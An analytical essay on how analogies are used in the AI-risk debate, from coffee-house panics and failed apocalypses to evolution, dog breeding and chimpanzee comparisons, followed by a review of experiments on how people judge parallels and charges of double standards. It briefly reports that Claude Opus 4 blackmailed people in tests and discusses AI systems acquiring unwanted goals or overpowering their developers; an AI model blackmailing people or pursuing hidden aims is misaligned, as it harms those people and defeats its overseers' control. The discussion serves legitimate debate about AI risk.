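According to algon33 in *The doomers were right*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared fears about AI to rulers' past fears that coffee houses would breed revolution. The argument is that coffee turned out to be harmless, so AI will too.

In 2024 Scott Alexander replied on his blog Astral Codex Ten with the parallel that someone once wrongly thought halibut weren't fish, so AI must be a kind of fish too. This copies the wording of the coffee argument, but people who mention coffee are presumably relying on something more, so the parallel may miss their point. Alexander looked for what that might be, partly because his own side argues the same way. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who warns about superintelligence, has pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard worked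 out how to produce one. A hostile listener could paraphrase this as "at least one thing was possible, so superintelligent AI is possible".

The coffee story may be an existence proof that fears can be mistaken. That refutes only people who are completely certain that AI will be disastrous, and few people are. Alexander notes that you can't change someone's mind about their chances in the lottery by naming a person who won.

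The speaker may instead have a base rate of false alarms in mind, and expect listeners to remember the panics over marijuana and violent video games. But listeners could just as easily remember tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin, which people worried about too little. The speaker would have to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers. Alexander describes showing this as somewhere between "nobody has done it" and "impossible in principle", and admits that requiring such proof would rule out most public argument.

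A warning about bias has the same problem. People may tend to worry too much, but they also tend to ignore problems that are frightening or expensive to fix. A listener needs to know which tendency is stronger in the case of AI before correcting for either, and that is close to what the dispute is about. One mistaken fear is also weak evidence of a general tendency, since anyone who looks for such a case will find one.

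Alexander's readers suggested narrower rules. One was that most threats don't come true when the person describing them gains by being believed. This is better because it gives a reason why such alarms would be false, and a listener can check whether the reason applies. Another reader thought that panics often come from prominent people who know little about the subject, but conceded that this doesn't fit Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI.

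### Were the alarms false?

The fear of coffee houses wasn't clearly mistaken. Alexander notes that people who met in them helped organise the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution. algon33 adds that machines did put textile workers out of work and books did make people worse at reciting epic poems from memory, but still thinks most of these changes were worth it. Saying that past fears "were wrong" can mean that the harm never happened or that the benefits outweighed it. Only the first meaning is reassuring about extinction, because extinction would leave nobody to enjoy the benefits.

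Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, reviewed 88 cases that people had cited as regulatory false alarms and found only four that met their definition. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, liked the idea of such a review but objected that their criteria treated many highly uncertain risks as real.

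Even if the count is right, it isn't the base rate that the coffee argument requires, because the 88 cases came from complaints about false alarms and not from a list of all warnings. The count mainly suggests that people's favourite examples of false alarms are unreliable. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* reports have the opposite bias. Hansen and Tickner explain in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that most of the reports' cases are early warnings that nobody acted on.

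### Failed apocalypses

Predictions of collapse or extinction are a closer parallel to AI risk than coffee is. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, and asks why so many people are always convinced that technology is about to destroy civilisation. It grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should evaluate separately.

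Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* compares Eliezer Yudkowsky with Paul Ehrlich, who predicted enormous famines. The famines didn't come, because agricultural efficiency tripled while the world's population doubled. This comparison is more useful than a bare list of failed predictions because it explains why Ehrlich was wrong. A sceptic can then suggest something that might outpace the danger from AI as harvests outpaced population, such as safety research, but the history of farming is no evidence that it will.

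*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* objects that nobody survives to observe a correct prediction of extinction, so people can only ever see such predictions fail. Suppose that 200 planets each face ten perils. On half of them each peril has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and on the other half the chance is 10 per cent. About 90 of the safer planets will survive and about 35 of the others. The inhabitants of all 125 will have seen ten predictions of extinction fail.

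The record is still some evidence, because 72 per cent of the surviving planets are of the safer kind, compared with 50 per cent at the start. Ordinary reasoning from ten lucky escapes gives the same answer. To reject that answer, you have to believe that your own survival can't count as evidence because you couldn't have observed anything else, and philosophers disagree about that. The objection also applies only to extinction, since famines on the scale Ehrlich predicted would have left plenty of people to record them.

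People can also disagree about which past cases to count. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, Scott Alexander answers the writer Freddie deBoer, who thinks we should assume our own time isn't special. Alexander prefers to look at the times humanity came closest to destroying itself. Those are bound to be recent, since people had no obvious way to do that before nuclear weapons. His choice of cases therefore makes the present look more dangerous than deBoer's does.

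### Harm now and harm later

Some critics of AI risk appeal to the present instead of the past. In 2021 the economist Daron Acemoglu wrote in the *Washington Post* that people should stop worrying about evil superintelligence and fear AI because it already threatens jobs and enables surveillance. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* reduces this to the claim that AI can't be dangerous later because it is dangerous now. It compares this to arguing that climate change can't cause mass famine by 2100 because it is already contributing to hurricanes and wildfires, or that nobody need fear an economic collapse because the Dow Jones index fell half a per cent yesterday.

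In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, a reader named Eugene Norman objected that present and future climate harms belong to one process that is speeding up, whereas narrow AI, which performs a limited task, need not lead to superintelligence. This difference is real, but it doesn't make present harms a reason to stop worrying about future ones. Present harms are a reason to expect worse if future harms have the same cause, and they are no evidence about future harms if the causes differ. The stock-market parallel avoids Norman's objection, since a bad day need not lead to a crash.

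Norman's point works better as a separate argument that superintelligence won't develop from present systems. Alexander replied that a learning program can be much more general than the skill it acquires. AlphaZero, which had taught itself Go, reached world-champion level at chess within a day. He expected such programs to keep becoming more general, and so far they have.

Acemoglu may have meant only that attention is scarce and present harms deserve more of it. The climate parallel doesn't refute that. Whether they do depends on how large each danger is and whether work on one takes effort away from the other. Alexander thinks the work often overlaps, since a method for learning how a parole algorithm reaches its decisions might also help reveal a more capable system's real goals.

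### The comparison with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to argue that AI systems won't want what developers train them to want. In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, part of their book's online supplement, they imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. It might come to like smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and any of these would get the barn painted. They think that something similar happened to human beings:

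| Line | Accepted case: evolution | Target: AI training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selection favoured people who left many descendants | Training favours models that act helpfully |
| 2 | Many different desires would have had that result in the ancestral environment | Many different desires would have that result in training |
| 3 (main dispute) | People acquired some of those desires, and not a wish to spread their genes | Models will acquire some of those desires, and not a wish to help |
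| 4 | Given sperm banks and contraception, people don't maximise their descendants | Given more intelligence and power, models won't act helpfully |

Yudkowsky and Soares ran an informal poll for evidence about people. It asked whether respondents would pay a shady superbeing one dollar to put one of their chromosomes into each of a million children born next year. About 49 per cent of the more than 1,500 respondents refused. Yudkowsky and Soares equate the offer with having 21,739 children, a million divided by a person's 46 chromosomes. (A child inherits only 23 chromosomes from each parent, so about 43,000 would be nearer.) They advise against taking the poll too seriously, since Yudkowsky's Twitter followers aren't typical and some may have distrusted the superbeing.

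The book also gives sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories, as an example of something people unexpectedly came to like, but this example fits less well. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* argues that selection favoured reproduction rather than calorie intake. Where sugar makes people obese and less fertile, sucralose may bring their behaviour closer to what selection favours.

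Human evolution shows that a process can select for one thing and produce minds that want another. Yudkowsky and Soares make a much stronger claim, that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". The comparison with evolution supports this claim only if AI training resembles evolution in whatever separated people's desires from reproduction.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that natural selection is a poor analogy for gradient descent. They founded the AI company Mechanize, whose work their critics consider dangerous. Selection can change an animal only through its genes, which hold far less information than its brain and nothing that it learns during its life. Gradient descent directly adjusts every parameter in a network. Barnett and colleagues think this is more like human learning, which also works directly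 on the connections that produce behaviour. Someone raised in a culture where everybody condemns lending at interest, for example, will very probably condemn it too.

However, that example favors their side. Children also learn to obey rules only when someone is watching, and human brains sometimes reward cruelty and cheating regardless of what parents teach.

Quintin Pope, who helped to write the overfitting objection, had attacked the comparison with evolution earlier. According to a summary of *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope argues that selection couldn't penalise a taste for ice cream because our ancestors had none, but developers can penalise behaviour they don't want. Pope also denies that the human case resembles training a system in one environment and using it in another. In Pope's view, modern people are more like a new system trained on new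 data, because they learn throughout their lives in the modern world.

One reply to the ice cream point is that developers can penalise only what appears in training, and may not know which desires to rule out.

Some people also cite evolution to predict that AI's abilities will leap ahead suddenly, as human abilities did. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the human leap to a peculiarity of evolution. Each generation of animals learns a great deal, but almost all of that knowledge is lost when they die. Humans pulled ahead once they could pass on much more of what they knew. AI training doesn't discard what a model has learned in this way, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same leap.

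### Wolves, dogs and tigers

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* proposes dog breeding as a better comparison because breeders, like AI developers, decide what to reward. Breeders selected dogs for getting along with people, and most breeds rarely attack anyone unprovoked. The post acknowledges that this isn't wholly reassuring, since superintelligent dogs might replace us with ideal owners who played with them more. It also argues that training has advantages over breeding, because breeders have to wait for useful mutations and can't write a concept like "what people want from a pet" into a genome.

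A defender of Yudkowsky and Soares's view replied with a comparison to tigers. Tigers are bright orange because many of their prey can't tell orange from green, so hunting didn't select against a colour that other animals can easily see. Selection may likewise leave an AI with dangerous traits that nobody thought to test for. Bulldogs and pugs are a simpler example, because breeders who selected for the faces they wanted also produced breathing problems.

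These cases show that selection has side effects, but not that the side effects are usually disastrous. Line 2 of the table has the same weakness as the counting argument for scheming, because how many desires would fit the training doesn't determine which ones it favours. Evolution adds one real example of an unwanted result, but the conditions differed from AI training in several ways.

One of those differences may matter a lot. Developers first train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, so the models have to understand words like "honesty" and "helpfulness" early on. Carlsmith uses this early understanding in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* to question whether AI motivations will be as alien as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness for selection to connect to their desires. Understanding a goal isn't the same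 as wanting it, since many biologists understand fitness and still use contraception. But they learned the concept as adults who already had desires, while developers can reward a model for acting on a concept while its motives are still forming.

In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, the pessimist grants that gradient descent and natural selection differ but says the differences aren't relevant to the lesson. If evolution could have adjusted every connection in the brain and penalised contraception from the start, people might still have ended up with other aims, so the differences don't make misalignment impossible. But it would be much harder to be sure of that outcome, and Yudkowsky and Soares need something close to certainty.

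### Does the comparison predict anything?

A comparison is more trustworthy if it also gets other things right. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* looks for other things that the comparison with evolution gets right. For example, training a model against attacks makes it more robust but usually worse at other things, just as bacteria that resist antibiotics lose out to ordinary bacteria when there are no antibiotics. These matches are suggestive, but they would be better evidence if somebody had used evolution to predict the results beforehand.

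Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory can explain anything a model does. The theory attributes bad behavior to alien desires and good behavior to training that taught the model to look nice. As a parallel, they describe a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The coworker might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, and perhaps most conceivable motives for sharing cookies aren't generous, but nobody concludes from this that the cookies are dangerous.

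The parallel is a good reply to anyone who infers bad motives from how many are possible, but a weaker defence of trusting a model's behaviour. If the company had spent months firing everyone who failed to bring cookies, you still shouldn't expect poison, but you could infer much less from the cookies about the generosity of the employees who remained.

Yudkowsky and Soares recommend looking at unusual cases, where different motives would lead to different behaviour. The first example in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is Claude Opus 4, which blackmailed people in tests. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail is rare and thoroughly human. Their answer counts against the word "alien", but it isn't very comforting, because a powerful system with ordinary human vices could also be dangerous.

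### Who is applying a double standard?

In 2024, Barnett complained more broadly that people who worry about AI are quick to find fault with "AI is like a toaster" or "AI is like Google Maps", but not with comparisons to a superior alien species. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but tear off your face as an adult. Barnett asked why the comparison shouldn't be to a golden retriever instead. He accepted that the chimpanzee comparison shows misalignment is possible, but not that it shows what is likely.

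Cotra argued that Google Maps is a poor comparison because people decided what it should do and wrote the code, whereas nobody writes an AI system's behaviour in that way. A critic who gives such a reason isn't applying a double standard. Barnett's complaint is fair when someone prefers the chimpanzee comparison to the retriever one without giving a similar reason.

Readers accused Barnett of reasoning by analogy himself. He expects AI systems to develop within human society, trained on our writing and selected for their usefulness, and calls this a straightforward extrapolation. One commenter called it reasoning by analogy "with extra steps". The essay he later wrote with Erdil and Besiroglu is open to a similar criticism. They dismiss a comparison between AI systems and captive dragons partly because dragons don't exist, but they reason from genetically engineered superhumans, who don't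 exist either. Showing that both sides rely on such comparisons may embarrass them in front of an audience, but it doesn't improve either comparison.

Anyone can produce an opposing comparison because an AI system resembles almost anything in some way. It is a product like a toaster, it can be copied like a virus, and people shape its behaviour as they do a child's or a dog's. A speaker who has already settled on a conclusion can pick a comparison that supports it.

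Stating a mechanism helps to break the tie, which is the point of Bartha's test. A chimpanzee raised in a house is dangerous partly because its ancestors, unlike a retriever's, weren't bred to live with people. Training changes an AI's network itself, which is closer to breeding an animal than to teaching it manners, so on this point an AI is more like the retriever. But retrievers are less intelligent than their owners, so they can't show whether good behaviour would last in a superintelligent system.

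When a comparison relies on how often something has happened, people should choose the comparison class before looking at the outcomes. Barnett recommends searching for all the relevant examples, including unwelcome ones. For past alarms, the two sides would have to agree on what counts as a warning, who must have given it and how much harm would make it true. If they disagree, as deBoer and Alexander do, each class is just another comparison that somebody chose.

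### Is "AI is different" an escape clause?

In 2026 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that believers in AI risk dismiss every unwelcome precedent by saying that AI is different. According to the writer, they say that past cases don't count because superintelligence is unlike anything before it, and that enough intelligence could get round any obstacle. Since nobody has specified the future system in detail, they can also claim that it differs from any precedent in whatever way their argument requires. The writer adds that scholars with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so predictions about an unprecedented technology should be even less reliable. This is a good reason for doubt, but it applies equally to confident predictions that AI will be safe.

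A commenter replied that the history of electricity, television and phones is a good guide to how AI will spread through the economy, but a poor guide to whether AI will automate all mental work, because there is a much clearer way for AI to do that than there ever was for a telephone. Here "AI is different" is an ordinary appeal to a relevant difference, since it rests on a specific feature of AI that blocks the inference about automation but not the one about economic spread.

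Alexander's reply to Acemoglu uses the phrase in the same way. Electricity also put people out of work and powers surveillance, so many of the complaints about present AI would count against electricity too. Alexander exempts superintelligence because it would be a new kind of actor, able to do harm that no human intended. That is a good reason not to rely on our experience with human misuse of technology, but it has no bearing on how often people exaggerate dangers.

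Barnett and colleagues point out that cars and planes became safer through successive versions. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that AI is different because people can't correct a system once it is able to overpower them, so safety methods have to work on the first try. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a large middle ground, where organisations like Microsoft are hard to shut off but can't take over the world. The two sides disagree about how quickly AI will cross that middle ground, and evidence could settle the question.

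The phrase becomes an excuse when somebody applies it only to unwelcome precedents. Someone who says AI is too new for the history of technology to be a guide can't use evolution as a guide either, unless they explain why it is an exception. Similarly, sceptics who reject the comparison with evolution because genes aren't parameters have to explain why they can compare AI with coffee. They can answer that they are comparing the people who worried about each, not coffee and AI themselves. But then they need to know how often such people have been right.

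## How do people weigh parallels and charges of double standards?

A parallel argument works only on someone who can see what it has in common with its target. Psychologists have studied this ability mainly with puzzles and short stories, because they can design these to share a structure and then check whether people notice it. Other researchers have measured how comparisons affect people's belief in the disputed claim, their judgment of the argument's quality, and their opinion of the speaker. These outcomes are easy to confuse, but a comparison can change one without changing the others.

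### Do people notice a useful parallel?

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a medical puzzle. A patient will die unless doctors destroy a stomach tumour, but they can't operate. A strong ray would destroy the tumour and also the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet.

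Some of the students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined, and the mines explode under a large force but not under a small group, so the general sends small groups down different roads that reach it at the same time. In one experiment with 143 students, the researchers told those who read a story to try using it on the puzzle. Of those who read about the fortress, 76 per cent found all or part of the solution, compared with 8 per cent of those who read no story. Another group read a story about a parade, with a similar setting and solution but a problem less like the doctor's, and 49 per cent of them succeeded. The students could use an imperfect parallel, but a closer match helped more.

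They did much worse when nobody told them to use the story. In a smaller experiment, 27 students memorised three stories, with the general's in the middle, before working on the puzzle. The researchers told 12 of them that one of the stories might contain a hint, and 11 of those 12 solved the puzzle. Only 3 of the other 15 solved it, and probably just one of those three had used the story. The two groups remembered the general's story equally well, so the students who failed remembered it but didn't think to use it.

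In a further experiment that left out the two distracting stories, 43 per cent of the students found the solution without a hint, and the total rose to 76 per cent after they were given one. These groups were small, but Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found that a hint helped significantly.

How often people notice parallels seems to depend a good deal on the circumstances. Gick and Holyoak tested whether people notice a parallel more readily when they are already stuck on the problem. They let some students work on the puzzle before reading the story, and found no benefit. However, Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people who had failed to solve a problem picked up a later cue to it without being told that it was relevant.

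In a dispute, the critic gives the hint by stating the parallel, as Belrose and Pope did when they compared scheming with overfitting. The low success rates without a hint matter more for people who have to think of a parallel themselves, or who accept an argument without noticing that it has the same fault as one they rejected earlier. Even with a hint, about a quarter of the students failed.

People can also copy a mistake from one case to another. Gick and Holyoak asked 45 students to solve the general's problem themselves before they saw the medical one. Twenty-four suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road, and 10 of these went on to suggest spreading the radiation over time. That doesn't work, because the healthy tissue would still receive as much radiation as the tumour. Only 3 of the other 21 students suggested this for the radiation. The good idea carried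 over about as often as the bad one. Of the 22 students who sent the general's troops down several roads, 9 later found the right way to use the rays. The researchers had asked for every idea that came to mind, so some students may have written down the bad idea while doubting it.

Comparing two examples may lead people to form a general rule, which they can apply more successfully than either example alone. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) built on earlier experiments in which people read two stories with the same kind of solution, such as the general's and another with different details. A critic might therefore do well to offer two parallels on unrelated subjects. Someone who hears both that water leads to heroin and that attending primary school leads to prison can set aside what is peculiar to water.

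### Can people tell a good match from a bad one?

Finding a parallel and judging it are quite different skills. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, tested them separately. Participants read a set of short stories and, about a week later, a new set that resembled the first in different ways. They wrote down any old story that a new one brought to mind. Either they or other people also rated how "sound" each match was, from 1 to 5, meaning how well someone could predict one story from the other.

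In one of the original stories, a hunter shoots at a hawk named Karla and misses because his arrows have no feathers. She gives him some of hers, and he is so grateful that he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. The table shows four ways of matching such a story, with results from an experiment in which 36 students did the memory task and 20 other people rated the matches.

| What the new story shares with the old one | New version of Karla's story | Old story recalled | Soundness rating |
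|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, events and plot | An eagle gives feathers to a sportsman who missed her, and he promises to leave eagles alone | 56% | 4.41 |
| Events and plot | A country sells computers to a neighbour whose missiles missed, and the neighbour promises to leave it alone | 12% | 4.16 |
| Characters and events | An eagle gives a sportsman feathers for protection, and he uses them to shoot her | 53% | 2.70 |
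| Events only | A country sells a neighbour computers for protection, and the neighbour uses them to attack it | 9% | 2.58 |

Stories about birds reminded people of other stories about birds, whether or not the plots were the same. But when people had both stories in front of them, they judged the match mostly by plot and gave hardly any weight to the birds. Across all the pairs, there was almost exactly zero correlation between how often people recalled a story and how sound they thought the match was.

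Gentner and colleagues checked several other explanations. The instructions in their first experiment had warned people against superficial resemblances, which might have influenced their ratings, but the ratings followed the same pattern without the warning. When asked simply how similar the stories were, people still rated the country that made peace as more similar to Karla than the eagle that was shot. People also remembered the plots, since in a later experiment they could use them to pick the better match when offered a choice.

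In another experiment, some new stories had only the same kinds of character in common with the old ones. For example, an original story about a small country that conquers its neighbour and then loses everything to a warlike power next door was matched with one about three countries competing for tourists. People rated matches like this as very poor, at 1.76, but recalled the original 17 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent when the new story shared the events and plot but had different characters. *Reviving inert knowledge* (Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009), a later paper by the same group, also concludes that surface similarities drive most of the comparisons that come to mind.

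If people recall and compare arguments as they do stories, someone who reads Podhoretz on marijuana is more likely to recall another argument about drugs than one about water. But once Heidelberger has mentioned water, the reader should be able to see that the two arguments match. Likewise, people thinking about AI may easily think of machines and clever animals, even when a less obvious case would have a more similar structure.

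This is encouraging for anyone who wants people to judge parallels, but the task was easier than judging a real dispute. The raters had no stake in whether Karla resembled Zerdia, the small country, and nobody argued that a difference between them was relevant. The raters could also understand everything in the stories, while someone judging a technical argument may be able to compare only the wording.

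### Does a parallel persuade anybody?

Communication researchers use the term "rebuttal analogy" for a comparison that answers an opponent. Whaley, in *Perceptions of rebuttal analogy*, describes it as both an argument and a social attack. For example, in 1988 US Secretary of State George Shultz raised the possibility of a quick vote on military aid if a ceasefire in Nicaragua broke down. House Speaker Jim Wright said this was like discussing the terms of a divorce during a wedding. The comparison gave a reason not to plan the vote, since planning it might help wreck the ceasefire, and it also made Shultz look foolish.

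The term covers more than structural parallels, though one of Whaley's examples has that form. The sociologist Henry Steadman said that the public judges the insanity defence by a few outrageous cases, which are a very small part of the total. The psychiatrist Abraham Halpern replied that this was like saying nuclear leaks aren't very serious because they don't happen often. His reply seems to miss the point, since Steadman was saying that the famous cases are a poor guide to the others. In another example, the journalist Al Hunt responded to an attack on Bill Clinton's deficit reduction plan by the budget director Richard Darman, who had himself run enormous deficits. Hunt compared Darman to the Boston Strangler criticising street crime. This was a charge of double standards, and Darman could still have been right about the plan.

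Whaley points out that analogy has long been considered persuasive, but there is little evidence that it is. Later experiments compared the same rebuttal with and without an analogy. In *Evaluations of Rebuttal Analogy Users* (1998), each participant read either one of four messages containing an analogy or a version that made the same argument without one. Participants thought speakers who used an analogy were less ethical and less competent.

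Whaley and Wagner (2000), in *Rebuttal analogy in persuasive messages*, used the same design and found that the analogy also made the speaker less likable. It affected what people thought about as they took in the message and what they remembered of the argument, but it made no significant difference to their attitudes toward the message.

An experiment with four messages can easily miss a modest effect, so this doesn't prove that analogies fail to persuade. The messages also used a type of analogy that is usually mocking. An analogy's degree of irony affects how strongly it works as an argument and as an insult, so a politer parallel might harm the speaker less. Scott Alexander's comparison of the coffee argument to a mistake about halibut makes the other side look silly. Katja Grace's parallel about corporations mostly doesn't, and believers in AI risk may find it easier to take seriously.

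### Some comparisons are much better than others

An experiment with only a few messages can't easily show whether people are reacting to a type of argument or to those particular messages. To try to separate the two, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021), in *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, wrote 336 arguments, one of each of 14 types for each side of 12 British political issues, such as fracking and a third runway at Heathrow. They showed people pairs of arguments and asked which was more persuasive.

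Appeals to expert authority were among the strongest types of argument on average, and personal attacks and arguments that relied on metaphor or imagery were the weakest. But the differences between types were modest, and arguments of the same type varied much more. For example, some comparisons with other countries were among the most persuasive arguments in the experiment, while others were among the least.

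None of the 14 types is quite the same as an argument by structural parallel. A comparison with another country is usually evidence about what a policy does, and a metaphor may contain no argument at all. But the results make it unlikely that all parallels are equally persuasive. Someone might find that parallels work very well after testing only Heidelberger's reply about water, but find the opposite after testing only Halpern's reply about nuclear leaks.

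Blumenau and Lauderdale also checked whether arguments rated as more persuasive actually change more people's opinions. They showed some of the arguments to different people and asked for their views on the policies. The arguments that the first group had rated more persuasive did shift opinion more, in the expected direction. On ordinary policy questions, ratings of arguments are therefore a reasonable guide to changes in belief, at least on average. The ratings don't show whether those beliefs are true, because the experiment had no right answer to questions such as whether Britain should build the runway.

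### What does a charge of double standards change?

In 2021 Belarus forced a passenger plane to land and arrested a dissident who was on board. When the United States and the European Union condemned this, Russia answered that in 2013 the American government had forced down the Bolivian president's plane to try to catch Edward Snowden. Chow and Levin describe two large survey experiments on replies like this in *Appendix of Diplomacy of Whataboutism and U.S. Foreign Policy Attitudes*.

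In the main experiment, 2,452 American adults read two fictional news reports set in 2027. In one, a foreign country had secretly given 60 million dollars to a candidate in France's presidential election. In the other, it was holding refugees in overcrowded and violent detention centres and planned to deport them all. The United States criticised the country and promised to punish it. The country was Russia, Turkey or Germany, chosen at random.

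The country then declined to comment, denied the accusation, or accused the United States of double standards. This countercharge cited recent American behaviour of the same kind, similar behaviour from several decades ago, or the torture of suspected terrorists. The report added that independent fact-checkers had confirmed what the country said about the United States. The table shows how many percentage points each countercharge lowered American support by, compared with no comment.

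| American misdeed cited in reply | Approval of how the US behaved | Support for economic sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar and recent | −18 | −10 |
| Similar but decades old | −13 | −9 |
| Unrelated (torture) | −7 | No significant change |

The accuser's identity made surprisingly little difference. Approval fell by 21 points when the accusation came from Russia and by 22 when it came from Germany, although a pretest had found that Americans liked Germany much more. Support for sanctions fell by 12 and 8 points, respectively. The effects were smaller when Turkey was the accuser, mainly in the refugee scenario, perhaps because people already knew about Turkey's part in the Syrian refugee crisis. The accusation reminds people of facts about their own country, which they may accept without trusting the foreign government that raises them.

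These effects on support for the critic are large, but neither question covered whether the foreign country had done what the United States said, or whether doing so was wrong. Someone can think Russia shouldn't interfere in French elections and still disapprove of an American government that complains about it while doing the same.

To explain the fall in approval, Chow and Levin asked about three other opinions. Doubts about whether the American government was sincerely committed to democracy or human rights accounted for nearly 32 per cent of the fall, and doubts about whether the United States was the right country to police others for about 12 per cent. Only about 5 per cent came from a belief that the two countries were morally equivalent. These shares depend on strong assumptions about which opinions cause which, but people's own explanations are consistent with these results. One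 person wrote "Pot calling the kettle black," and such charges of hypocrisy were more common after people read about recent American interference.

A pretest with 425 people suggests the same split. Mentioning similar American misdeeds made people less likely to see the United States as morally superior, but it didn't change whether they thought the American criticism was justified, which depended on what the foreign country had done. This is weak evidence because few people saw each of the many versions.

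Much of this reaction is sensible. If a government keeps doing what it condemns in others, that is evidence about its motives. The reaction would be a mistake only if people also concluded that the condemned behaviour was acceptable, and the experiment mostly didn't measure that.

It is less clear how carefully people weighed similarity. In a pretest, Chow and Levin asked 722 people to rate how similar various American actions were to the foreign country's, on a seven-point scale. In the election scenario, the scores all fell between 4.02 and 4.14, even though the actions included torture and military coups as well as interference in elections. Chow and Levin then changed the wording to refer to a more recent period for the main experiment. Torture did less damage in that experiment, but perhaps not because everyone had compared the two offences and found a relevant difference.

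### Does it help to answer the charge?

A follow-up experiment in January 2022, with 3,200 American adults, tested possible American replies to the accusation. In some versions, a US spokesperson dismissed it as irrelevant. In others, the spokesperson admitted fault but said that the United States, unlike the other country, had dealt with the problem. In a third set, the spokesperson said either that American interference in elections was meant to protect democracy or that the United States had accepted millions of refugees since 1975, depending on the scenario.

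None of these replies made a significant difference in the election scenario. In the refugee scenario, pointing to America's wider record won back about 8 points of approval, and admitting fault won back about 11.

The simple dismissal failed in both scenarios. It is the political version of saying that two cases are "not the same thing" without explaining why. The claim about protecting democracy also failed, even though it offered a relevant difference. People may have doubted the claim, or thought that good motives don't excuse secretly paying for a candidate's campaign. A defender who names a difference still has to persuade the audience that it exists and matters.

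The reply that worked best admitted part of the charge. People in the dispute over AI risk may be able to do something similar. For example, a sceptic accused of relying on weak comparisons could admit it, drop them and keep the arguments that don't need them. The experiments didn't test this, however, and a government that promises to treat refugees better is in a different position from a writer who withdraws an analogy.

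### How reasonable do people think these replies are?

In *The (Un)Reasonableness Of Ad Hominem Fallacies* (1998), a University of Amsterdam study, 92 Dutch secondary-school pupils read 48 short dialogues and rated each reply from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). In 36 of the dialogues, the reply attacked the other speaker by insulting them, questioning their motives or accusing them of not practising what they preached. For example, one speaker advises another to eat less chocolate, and the other replies that the adviser's own tummy is getting bigger. In a scientific discussion, one speaker criticises a colleague's statistics, and the colleague replies that the critic's own are no better.

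The other 12 replies were sound, though some were just as personal. In one example, a speaker says, "you can safely trust me with that car", and the other person replies that the speaker has borrowed it twice and damaged it both times. That record is relevant because they are arguing about whether the speaker can be trusted with the car. In the chocolate example, the speaker's own habits aren't relevant, because advice about chocolate can be good even if the person giving it eats too much.

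*The (Un)Reasonableness of Ad Hominem Fallacies* reports that pupils found ad hominem attacks unreasonable. They rated accusations of inconsistency as more reasonable than the other attacks, but less reasonable than reasoned answers. In scientific discussions, however, they thought accusing a critic of the same fault was as unreasonable as insulting the critic. People seem to expect politicians and parents to be consistent, but want scientists to respond to the criticism itself.

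After 13 years of such experiments on 24 kinds of fallacy, van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2014) conclude that ordinary people find fallacious moves unreasonable and sound ones reasonable. Garssen states this conclusion for clear cases in *Seemingly Unreasonable Ad Hominem Fallacies and Legitimate Personal Attacks*. Parallels about AI risk are seldom clear cases. A charge of double standards that contains a parallel can sound much like "look who's talking", and the participants who judged the Amsterdam dialogues did not have to tell the two apart.

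People may also call a reply unreasonable without ignoring it. In *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, Bhatia and Oaksford (2015) ran a version of the Amsterdam experiment with about 140 people and measured how far the replies changed their beliefs. They found people extremely sensitive to whether a remark about a speaker bears on the truth of what the speaker says. One of the Amsterdam dialogues suggests why. A researcher doubts that smoking causes cancer, and the other speaker replies that the tobacco industry pays for the research. The funding is a good reason to trust the claim less, even though it doesn't refute the researcher's evidence.

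The two sets of results are compatible if people apply one standard to manners and another to evidence. Somebody might think it improper to bring up the tobacco money and still be right to take it into account. Bhatia and Oaksford think it highly unlikely that jurors could disregard a witness's bad character when a court tells them to. They didn't test jurors, but their results suggest that telling the judge of a debate to ignore personal attacks may not work.

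### Do people give a parallel the right weight?

People's existing beliefs affect how they rate arguments. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes an experiment in which people gave their views on eight political topics and then rated arguments about them. They could tell good arguments from bad ones, but whether an argument supported their side affected their ratings about three times as much as its quality did.

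This bias may affect how readers judge a parallel in two ways. A reader who likes the target's conclusion has a reason to look for differences between the cases, and one who likes the parallel's conclusion has a reason to deny that it is false. Someone who fears both AI and large corporations could dismiss Grace's parallel for either reason. The experiment didn't include parallels, so it can't show whether they increase or reduce the bias. They might reduce it, since a critic can choose a subject the reader has no strong opinion about, such as whether water leads to heroin.

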